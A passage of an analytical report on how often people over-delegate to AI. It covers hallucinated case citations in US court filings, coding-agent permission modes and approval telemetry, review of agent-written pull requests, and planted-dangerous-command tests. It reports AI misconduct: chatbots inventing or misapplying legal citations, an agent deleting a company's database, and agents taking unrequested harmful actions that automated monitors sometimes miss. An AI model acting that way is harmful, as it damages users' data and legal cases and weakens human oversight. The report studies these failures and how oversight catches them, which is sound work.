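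These figures measure how often a randomly chosen court case has a documented hallucination, but they don't show how often people who use AI fail to check it, because most of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI. Clio makes the same point and adds that its count includes only hallucinations that someone caught.

We can estimate the number of AI-assisted cases from Shah and Levy's figures. Their detector flagged 66 of the 800 complaints from 2023 onward, or 8.25%. If the same share of the 40 million cases involved AI, there were 3.3 million AI-assisted cases, and the rate of documented hallucinations rises to one per 3,500 of them. If the true share was only 1%, the rate would be one per 420.

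The 40 million also include state courts, which handle over 90% of US civil cases, and fake citations are harder to find there because state records are less accessible. Comparing only federal cases gives a closer match. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases with AI problems in the first quarter of 2026. According to Cohen-Sasson, people have filed an average of 37,765 federal civil cases a quarter since ChatGPT's release, excluding prisoners' petitions.

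| Cases in the denominator | Caught cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US court cases since January 2023 | 955 | 40,000,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| The same, AI-assisted only (8.25%) | 955 | 3,300,000 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Federal civil cases, one quarter | 220 | 37,765 | 1 in 170 |
| The same, AI-assisted only (18%) | 220 | 6,800 | 1 in 31 |

The figure in the last row is more than 1,000 times the figure in the first, though both describe documented AI mistakes in American courts. One in 31 is probably too high. The 220 cases include at least one appeal, but the total of 37,765 excludes appeals. Federal filings were also growing, so the first quarter of 2026 probably had more than the average number. A lawsuit can also contain dozens of documents, so AI may have helped with a later one even when a person wrote the complaint alone.

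Using complaints to estimate AI use in briefs is also risky. In a complaint, the plaintiff mainly tells the court what happened and which laws the defendant broke, which requires little case law. Arguments from earlier decisions come later, in briefs and motions, where most hallucinated citations appear. Cohen-Sasson found a median of six legal citations per 1,000 words in freely written complaints with a high AI score, but that count includes statutes and regulations. Someone may write the complaint alone and use a chatbot when the other side asks the judge to dismiss the case, or may have hired a lawyer by then. So the AI-assisted share of briefs could be well above or below 18%.

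Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That is clearly true relative to all litigation, but it could be wrong relative to AI-assisted briefs, even without counting the cases that courts missed.

### The citations that nobody catches

Knowing how many fake citations AI systems produce helps in estimating how many go undetected. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models, each the default free model at some point between 2023 and late 2025. They based the tasks on documents that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up every one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name.

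The rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested. These rates are lower bounds because Liu and colleagues didn't count real cases cited for points they don't support.

Suppose that someone asks GPT-5.1 for a brief with ten citations and files it without checking. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being fake, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are real is (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰, or about 51%. The chance of at least one fake is

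1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰ ≈ 49%

With the best GPT-4o model the figure would be 12%, and with GPT-3.5 about 94%.

But the errors may not be independent. A chatbot is more likely to invent cases on an obscure question, where few real ones exist, than on a familiar one, so the fakes may be concentrated in briefs on obscure questions. In an extreme case, if one brief in ten had a 65.7% error rate and the other nine had no errors, the average would still be 6.57%, but only about 10% of briefs would contain a fake. Any variation in error rate between briefs, with the same average, puts the figure below 49%.

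Some briefs contain many fake cases. According to Charlotin's database, a Texas appeals court found in January 2026 that nearly all the cases in one brief seemed to be fictitious. Independent errors at GPT-5.1's rate would almost never produce such a brief, but the database doesn't identify which AI model was used, and a weaker one may have invented more cases.

### Why caught cases can't give the unchecked share

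We can now put the pieces together. Let *u* be the share of AI-assisted briefs that people file unchecked, *h* the chance that an unchecked brief contains a hallucinated citation, and *d* the detection rate, here the share of briefs with hallucinated citations that end up on the list. If only unchecked briefs contain fakes, then

caught cases ÷ AI-assisted briefs = *u* × *h* × *d*

This is a shorter version of the chain from use to record in the first section. Suppose that each of the 6,800 AI-assisted federal cases contained one ten-citation brief by GPT-5.1, so that *h* is 0.49. Then

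*u* × *d* = 220 ÷ (6,800 × 0.49) ≈ 0.066

(It is a coincidence that this is so close to GPT-5.1's error rate.) The calculation gives the product of the unchecked share and the detection rate, and many pairs of numbers have that product:

| If the detection rate is | then the unchecked share is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 6.6% | 100% |

The same 220 cases could come from a court system where nearly everyone checks and judges catch every lapse, or from one where two-thirds of people skip the check and judges catch a tenth of the lapses. Better figures for AI use and AI errors would change the 0.066 but would never separate the rate of skipped checks from the rate of detection. Because the detection rate can't exceed 100%, the figures can only set a minimum. On these assumptions, people left at least 6.6% of AI-assisted briefs unchecked.

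If *h* is lower because fakes cluster, the minimum rises, and with *h* at 0.10, as in the extreme example above, it would be 32%. If people also file fakes that they looked for and missed, the minimum falls, because some of the 220 briefs were checked carelessly rather than not at all.

The detection rate is certainly below 100%. In a January 2026 case, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court warned a man without a lawyer but didn't establish whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's reference-checking software then found at least two. Opposing lawyers don't always check for fakes either. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that they have no general duty to investigate an opponent's filings, although in recent rulings courts have increasingly expected them to check the citations. When a case settles or ends early, the judge may never issue a decision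 that could mention a fake. Cohen-Sasson found that 48% of freely written complaints with a high AI score ended before the two sides had properly joined the dispute, compared with 39% of the others.

Detection also depends on the kind of error. A quick search exposes a fabricated case, but as Hicks notes, someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the point it's cited for. The errors in *Mata* would have been harder to catch if ChatGPT had cited six real but irrelevant decisions.

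Less visible errors may be far more common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law and graded 5,140 citations to specific legal rules. Of these, 1.6% referred to rules that didn't exist and 45.2% referred to real rules that didn't support the claim. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. American case law may be different, but if newer models mostly replace invented cases with misused ones, fewer filings will be caught even though the briefs are still wrong and people still aren't reading the sources.

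Even paid legal research tools that look up real documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That study defined hallucination more broadly than Liu and colleagues did, so its rates aren't comparable with GPT-5.1's 6.57%. But they do mean that a lawyer who trusts a professional tool without reading the cases may be over-delegating too.

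### Auditing a random sample

Researchers could draw briefs at random, look up every citation and count the fakes. They would then not need to estimate what share of the fakes judges notice.

Researchers have done this for academic papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that one team checked 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and found hallucinated references in 295. The share of papers with hallucinated references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

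There seems to be no openly published figure of this kind for court filings. Ash (2026), in *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, asks the right question, which is what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. Filevine, another legal software company, used its own tool to check lawyers' filings from 68 federal cases and found at least one issue in every document. But the company started with cases in which a judge had already identified problems, so the tool was bound to find issues and the check can't answer that question.

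Auditing 1,000 briefs would give a rough estimate of how many AI-assisted briefs go unchecked. Suppose that 18% of the briefs are AI-assisted, that people leave 30% of those unchecked and that 49% of the unchecked ones contain hallucinated citations. The audit would then find about 26 briefs with hallucinated citations (1,000 × 0.18 × 0.30 × 0.49). From that count, the auditors would estimate an unchecked share of about 30% (26 ÷ (1,000 × 0.18 × 0.49)), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20% to 43%. Checking how many of the 26 appear in Charlotin's database would also give a first, very rough estimate of the detection rate. Comparing two independent lists of caught cases (capture–recapture) would cost less than an audit but has its own problems.

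Looking up every citation by hand is slow, and AI could speed it up. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal text, many with deliberate citation errors. According to their summary, GPT-5 with access to legal databases caught all the citations to non-existent cases and 97.1% of those with the wrong case name. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. The system also raised many false alarms, so people would have to confirm its findings before using them to count citation errors.

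Even a perfect audit would find only the unchecked briefs that contain an error. To estimate how many people filed an unchecked brief that had no errors, the auditors would need to know how often the AI systems those people used make mistakes, and most filings don't name the system.

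## Logs from coding agents: auto-approve modes, permission prompts and code review

Companies that make coding agents know how much people use them, because the software automatically records sessions, permission prompts and clicks. These records, called telemetry, supply a denominator for calculating how often people over-delegate. Courts lack one because they don't know how many people use AI to draft their filings. But a log of a user clicking "yes" doesn't show whether the user read the command first.

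### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent works in a loop. The AI model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The program around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. A permission setting determines which actions need the user's approval first.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the settings in Claude Code:

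| Setting | What the agent can do without asking the user | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run harmless look-up commands | The user's answer to each prompt |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder | Prompts for most other commands |
| Plan | Read and explore, but not edit | The user's answer to the finished plan |
| Auto | Most actions | A second AI model, which blocks actions it judges unsafe |
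| Bypass permissions | Almost anything | Rules that forbid particular actions, and a few remaining prompts |

Anthropic's Manual mode lets the user approve an action once or allow it from then on. The second choice creates a standing rule, and some of these rules are much broader than they look. A rule that allows every Python command lets the agent do nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

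Other agents ask for permission at different points. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks mainly before doing something outside it, such as using the network. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished changes, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Prompts from Codex therefore cover a different mix of actions from prompts in Claude Code's Manual mode, so their approval rates aren't comparable.

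### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of how people use these settings. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions of experience. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

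But the people at 750 sessions are an unusual group. The data covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out 152 days later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Some of them may have preferred auto-approve from the start. The curve could rise without anyone changing their habits if people who dislike prompts use the product more. Following the same users over time would show how much of the increase comes from growing trust.

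Interrupting an agent is also different from checking its work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had already got enough help. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they add context or correct Claude in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less comforting, concluding from the same data that experienced users grant agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

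An interruption may also come too late. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. A low interruption rate doesn't prove inattention, because someone who watches every step and sees nothing wrong never interrupts.

### A million actions outside Claude Code

The same study drew 998,481 tool calls at random from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a search or sending an email. Claude classified the calls. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

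The worst over-delegation would be among irreversible calls with no human involved, and the study doesn't report how many there were, so both figures are less reassuring than they sound. The sample had about 8,000 irreversible calls and about 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement. The overlap could be anywhere from zero, if companies involved a person in every irreversible action, to 8,000, if they never did. If irreversibility and human involvement were unrelated, it would be about 2,200.

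The 73% figure could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. But a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The figure also counts an agent that makes 10,000 calls 10,000 times as heavily as an agent that makes one.

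Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This could indicate over-delegation, since more can go wrong in complex work. But approving every step is also less practical when there are hundreds of them, and a user may do better to test the result.

### Do people give agents too little freedom?

Anthropic believes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". If Anthropic is right, under-delegation may be a more common error than over-delegation.

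METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In actual use, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The length of those extreme turns grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This steady growth suggests that existing models could already do more than users asked of them, because if the growth had come only from better models, it should have jumped with each release.

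The comparison with METR is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges, because METR's five hours is how long a person would need, and an agent may finish the same task in minutes. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised, unless failures do little harm and are easy to spot. Even if the average user is too cautious, a minority can be reckless. One user's caution in approving every spelling correction in a hobby project doesn't offset the risk another takes by giving an agent unrestricted access to a hospital's records.

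Other evidence from inside Anthropic is more direct. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But better models may explain both changes, so the figures don't prove that the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

People who delegate more also seem to know more about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert led to about 12. About 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success, compared with 15% of novice sessions.

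This counts against the idea that people hand over long stretches of work mainly because they don't understand it. However, Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a user who gives precise instructions and confirms that everything works may score well on both.

### The August 2026 figures

In August 2026, Anthropic published new figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code. They use several different denominators:

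| Figure | What was counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Approvals | Permission prompts |
| 39% | Rejections | Plans that Claude presented for approval |
| 25% | Sessions that started with prompts bypassed | Interactive sessions |
| 62% | People who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users |
| 49.5% | People who had written a standing rule for shell commands | Active command-line users, June 2026 |

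(A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system.)

The 62% is a lifetime figure, so a user who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts the same as one who bypasses every prompt every day. It also tends to rise as users gain experience, because anyone who has clicked once stays in the count. The 25% is closer to a rate of current behavior, but it could mean that a quarter of users always bypass prompts or that all users do so a quarter of the time.

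The standing rules are more worrying. Anthropic adds that 5% have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with a rule that lets Claude run practically anything could be 48% or about 24% (0.48 × 49.5%). Either way, many people who appear to be using Manual mode have switched off much of its protection.

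The rules also affect the 97% approval rate. Once someone clicks "don't ask again" for a command, later uses of it don't produce prompts, so they aren't counted in the rate.

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in an earlier post, so refusals had fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands. A change in who was using the product, or in which commands still needed approval, could also explain the fall.

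### Why 97% is not a rate of over-delegation

Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were safe.

Let *b* be the share of prompts that the user should refuse, *c* the catch rate (the share of those bad prompts that the user does refuse) and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses anyway. Approvals consist of the harmless prompts that the user lets through and the bad ones that the user misses:

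approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*)

Very different situations produce the same 97%. The numbers in this table are invented except the 13.6% catch rate, which comes from an experiment in which Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a planted dangerous command.

| Situation | *b* | *c* | *f* | Approval rate | Bad prompts approved, per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user catches everything | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0 |
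| The user catches half | 1% | 50% | 2.5% | 97% | 5 |
| The user refuses at random | 1% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 10 |
| Poor checking, few bad prompts | 0.1% | 13.6% | 3% | 97% | 0.9 |
| Poor checking, many bad prompts | 22% | 13.6% | 0% | 97% | 190 |

To work out how many bad prompts users approve, we need to know *b* and *c*. Researchers could estimate *b* by having experts grade a random sample of real prompts, then use the same sample to count how many of the bad prompts were refused by users.

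OpenAI's records provide limited evidence about *b*. Codex has a setting called Auto-review, in which a second agent answers permission requests instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. If it were always right, and if Claude Code's prompts were similar, *b* would be about 1%. Bad prompts could then account for at most one of the three percentage points of refusals in Claude Code, so at least two-thirds of refusals would be of harmless commands.

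Refusing a harmless command can be sensible, since the user may want the agent to try something else. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

Even *b* and *c* together wouldn't give a rate of over-delegation, because whether someone over-delegates also depends on the stakes. The log shows the same clicks whether a user approves commands without reading them in a disposable test folder or on a machine that can reach a live database.

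The formula also shows that users could reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands while paying equal attention to both. This weakens Anthropic's inference from the higher rate that users scrutinize plans more than individual commands. The option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user ask for changes, and many safe plans need changes. If users caught half of what they should refuse and refused nothing else, they would reject 39% of plans when 78% needed work, and 3% of commands when 6% were bad.

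### Harm in flagged sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

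It doesn't follow that 6.3% of all manual sessions go badly wrong, since the flagged sessions are the suspicious ones. The comparison between the two modes is also uncertain, because it depends on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags in each. Suppose that 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto sessions each include 100 with serious harm, and that the system flags 50 of those in each group. If it also flags 744 harmless manual sessions and 2,033 harmless auto sessions, the shares come out as follows:

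- manual: 50 ÷ 794 = 6.3%
- auto: 50 ÷ 2,083 = 2.4%

The two modes would be equally dangerous, and false alarms would account for the whole gap. Auto sessions could well produce more false alarms because the agent runs longer without interruption and so has more chances to do something that looks suspicious.

People also choose which mode to use, and Anthropic advises them to review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more dangerous work. Many users also have standing rules that let commands run in manual mode without anyone seeing them. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of those rules, so some of its advantage may be over the rules rather than over human judgment.

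A fairer test would randomly assign similar sessions to the two modes and grade all of them, or a random sample, whether or not the safety system had flagged them.

### What the new default does to the figures

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. By November, according to Anthropic, auto mode was the default on every plan in the current version of Claude Code for the terminal and for VS Code, a code editor.

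Users previously had to turn off routine prompts, but since the change they have to turn them on. The share of sessions without these prompts will therefore be much higher after August, even if nobody has become more trusting. The February curve, which rose from 20% to over 40% with experience, also can't continue in its old form, because new users now start with automatic approval.

In an invented example, 25 of 100 sessions bypass permissions and 75 use Manual mode before auto mode is introduced. Afterward, 20 bypass permissions, 70 use auto mode and 10 use Manual mode. Sessions without routine prompts rise from 25% to 90%, but sessions that bypass permissions, and so have hardly any checks, fall from 25% to 20%. A researcher who counted both bypass and auto mode sessions as "auto-approve" would report a large rise in delegation and miss the fall in the riskiest kind.

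The approval rate for prompts will also measure something different. Some of the remaining prompts will go to people cautious enough to return to Manual mode. Others will appear because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. Those prompts probably involve riskier actions than the old ones did. So even if the approval rate fell to 90%, users might be no more careful than before.

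Whether accepting the new default is over-delegation depends partly on what it replaces. In the earlier post, Anthropic reports that this screening missed 17% of the 52 unwanted actions it had collected from real sessions. With so few actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The company calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all prompts, but arguably a step backward for those who had been checking each action carefully. Researchers can't use a log of clicks to tell careful users from people who approved everything without reading.

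### Records from other companies

OpenAI's published figures are more about its automated reviewer than its users. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They also describe Full Access, a mode that removes the approvals without adding a reviewer. The share of sessions run in Full Access would be the closest match for Anthropic's 25%, but it can't be calculated from the 200-fold reduction.

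The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. UpGuard says that one in five developers had given agents unrestricted permission to take high-risk actions. The figure doesn't depend on Anthropic's own telemetry, but the sample is unusual. The files hold settings for one person's own copy of a project, and people who publish such files may be less careful than average. Some may also have been experimenting on a machine with nothing valuable on it. The files don't show how often agents used the permissions.

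Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records from companies that use Jellyfish's software. It defines supervision as the percentage of a turn during which the user is active, and counts 30% or less as low. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length and in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns.

Much of this difference follows from how a turn is defined. A turn runs from one human input to the next, so a very long turn is one in which the user gave no input for a long time. Someone who reads the agent's output closely without responding counts as inactive. The agent also wasn't necessarily doing anything risky during a long turn. One run lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for automated tests to finish.

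### Do reviewers get used to agent-written code?

A user who approves commands carelessly may still read the finished code with care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some of the agent's actions without a close look. Permission prompts and code review therefore need separate figures.

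On GitHub, a contributor proposes changes to a project in a pull request. Reviewers can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it, and merging it adds the changes to the project. Because many projects are public, researchers can study reviews without access to a company's logs.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

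These approval rates are far lower than the 97% for permission prompts, but they measure something different. A reviewer can comment on a pull request without approving or refusing it, and one pull request can receive several reviews before someone approves it.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many good experiences. To test whether reviewers were becoming more lenient toward everyone, they collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, and found no such general trend. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent-written changes and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agent-written ones.

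But the agents may have been getting better. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and better code would raise approvals for agents without raising them for people. The formula for permission prompts shows why approvals alone can't distinguish better code from less careful review. If every review that didn't approve counts as a refusal, and reviewers never refuse good code (*f* = 0), the approval rate is 1 − *bc*, where *b* is the share of submissions that need work and *c* is the share of those that reviewers catch. The rise from 30.1% to 36.8% could then mean that *b* fell from 78% to 70% while the catch rate stayed at 90%, or that *b* stayed at 78% while the catch rate fell from 90% to 81%.

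The fall in comments doesn't separate the two explanations as well as Yu and colleagues suggest. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply, whereas the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But comments only show which problems a reviewer reported, so someone who inspects good code thoroughly may leave none.

Separating reviewers' experience from the calendar date gives better evidence for habituation. Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had done. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%. If improving agents fully explained the rise, the date should have mattered more. However, each person's experience increases over time, so the model may not separate the two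 effects cleanly. Over several months, people can also learn to give an agent clearer instructions and more suitable tasks, so the code they review would improve with their experience.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. One possible measure is how often somebody later has to fix the merged code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compares these fixes for agent-written and human-written pull requests. To test for habituation, researchers would need to track the fixes over time for each reviewer. If reviewers approve more and the fixes become rarer, their growing trust is probably justified, but if the fixes become more common, they are probably missing more.

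### Agent-written changes that no person reviewed

*Habituation at the Gate* starts from reviews, so it can't count changes that nobody reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and 15.9% showed some human participation.

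Agent-written and human-written code both get little recorded attention. In projects with both kinds of pull request, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Duma and colleagues also point out that a maintainer may read a change and accept it without leaving a comment. For both reasons, it would be misleading to quote the result as "people ignore 84% of agent-written code".

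Even when review rates are equal, agent-written changes may get less human scrutiny. A person who writes a change has at least seen it, but an unreviewed change from an agent may have had no human reader. Human participation can also be very slight, since a bare "looks good to me" counted as a review. In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, 26% of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with 1.6% for human-written changes.

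The 61.4% includes pull requests that were never merged, and unreviewed code does little harm if nobody merges it. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that pull requests reviewed only by AI had a merge rate of 45.2%, compared with 68.4% for those reviewed only by people. It is therefore better to measure over-delegation as a share of merged changes.

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the share for human-written ones, which was about 14%.

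This finding and the finding that scrutiny is weakening could both be true, although they seem to conflict and Agarwal and colleagues present them as a disagreement. Projects may be reviewing more of their agents' changes while individual reviewers look at each one less closely. The studies also cover different periods. The reviews that Yu and colleagues studied end in the summer of 2025, when the fall in unreviewed merges had barely begun. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, in research on 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

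Agarwal and colleagues' data also produces quite different figures depending on how one averages it. The 12% pools all the merged changes in one month, so large projects dominate. Giving each project equal weight and including the whole period raises the share without human review to 34.5%:

| Who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
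| Only the person who submitted the change | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The person who submits an agent-written change is usually the developer who set the agent to work, and the measured rate of independent review depends on how that developer is counted. If the developer counts as an independent reader of the agent's code, 65.5% of agent-written changes had an independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the developer counts as the author, the rate for agent-written changes drops to 25.4%, about half the human rate.

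The developer's reading of the agent's work should count as a check when measuring over-delegation, because the question is whether a person examined what the agent did. But it may be a weak check, because a developer who misunderstood the problem when giving the instructions may not notice the same misunderstanding in the agent's solution.

A change merged without human review isn't necessarily a case of over-delegation. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, the share of agent-written changes without review was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. The projects' developers seem to have skipped reviews mainly where they expected little harm. Reading a random sample of the unreviewed changes would show whether they were right.

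## Tests with known right answers: how often people catch an AI's mistake

A log of permission prompts shows how users answered, but not whether they answered correctly. In a planted-error test, researchers know the correct answer because they insert a mistake or a dangerous action themselves. They then count how many people stop it.

A planted-error test measures the catch rate, one of the two numbers missing from the approval-rate formula. It can't measure the other, the share of real prompts that users should refuse, because the researcher decides how many mistakes to plant.

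### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

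Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The company's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Some of those refusals may have been luck. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts, most of them probably harmless. If the testers also refused 3% of prompts whatever the command, the share who spotted the danger was (13.6 − 3) ÷ 97, or about 11%. By the same calculation, it was about 2% late in a session. To settle this, we would need the testers' refusal rate for harmless prompts, which Anthropic doesn't give.

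Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could a difference between the groups, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Someone who reads every prompt works slowly and may never reach the fiftieth, so the late group could contain more people who click through quickly and would have missed the command early on too. Whether this happened depends on how the researchers chose when to make the swap.

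When each person is tested only once, nobody is on guard from an earlier dangerous command. But a single test can't show whether all testers are careless most of the time or a few are careful all of the time. Suppose each tester had faced ten dangerous commands. If everyone had the same 13.6% chance of catching each one, 77% of testers would have caught at least one (1 − 0.864¹⁰). If 13.6% of testers read everything and the rest read nothing, only 13.6% would have caught any. The number of users who over-delegate would be very different in the two cases.

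A more serious limit is that the testers had nothing to lose. They were working on someone else's practice project, and a tester who noticed the command may have approved it because it couldn't hurt anyone. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was watching, which usually makes people more careful. Developers at work also have deadlines that paid testers don't.

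Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It reported the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and a low human catch rate was a main argument for the change. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but the company decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous and didn't list them in the announcement, so outsiders can't judge how easy they were to spot.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

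A browser game gave a much higher catch rate. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and a wrong answer loses them points and freezes the game for a few seconds. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, in which the average player caught 66.3% of the threats.

The catch rate depended on the kind of threat:

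| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a fake package with a familiar-looking name | 33.4% |
| Reading things outside the task | Opening a file of passwords for a cloud service | 35.0% |

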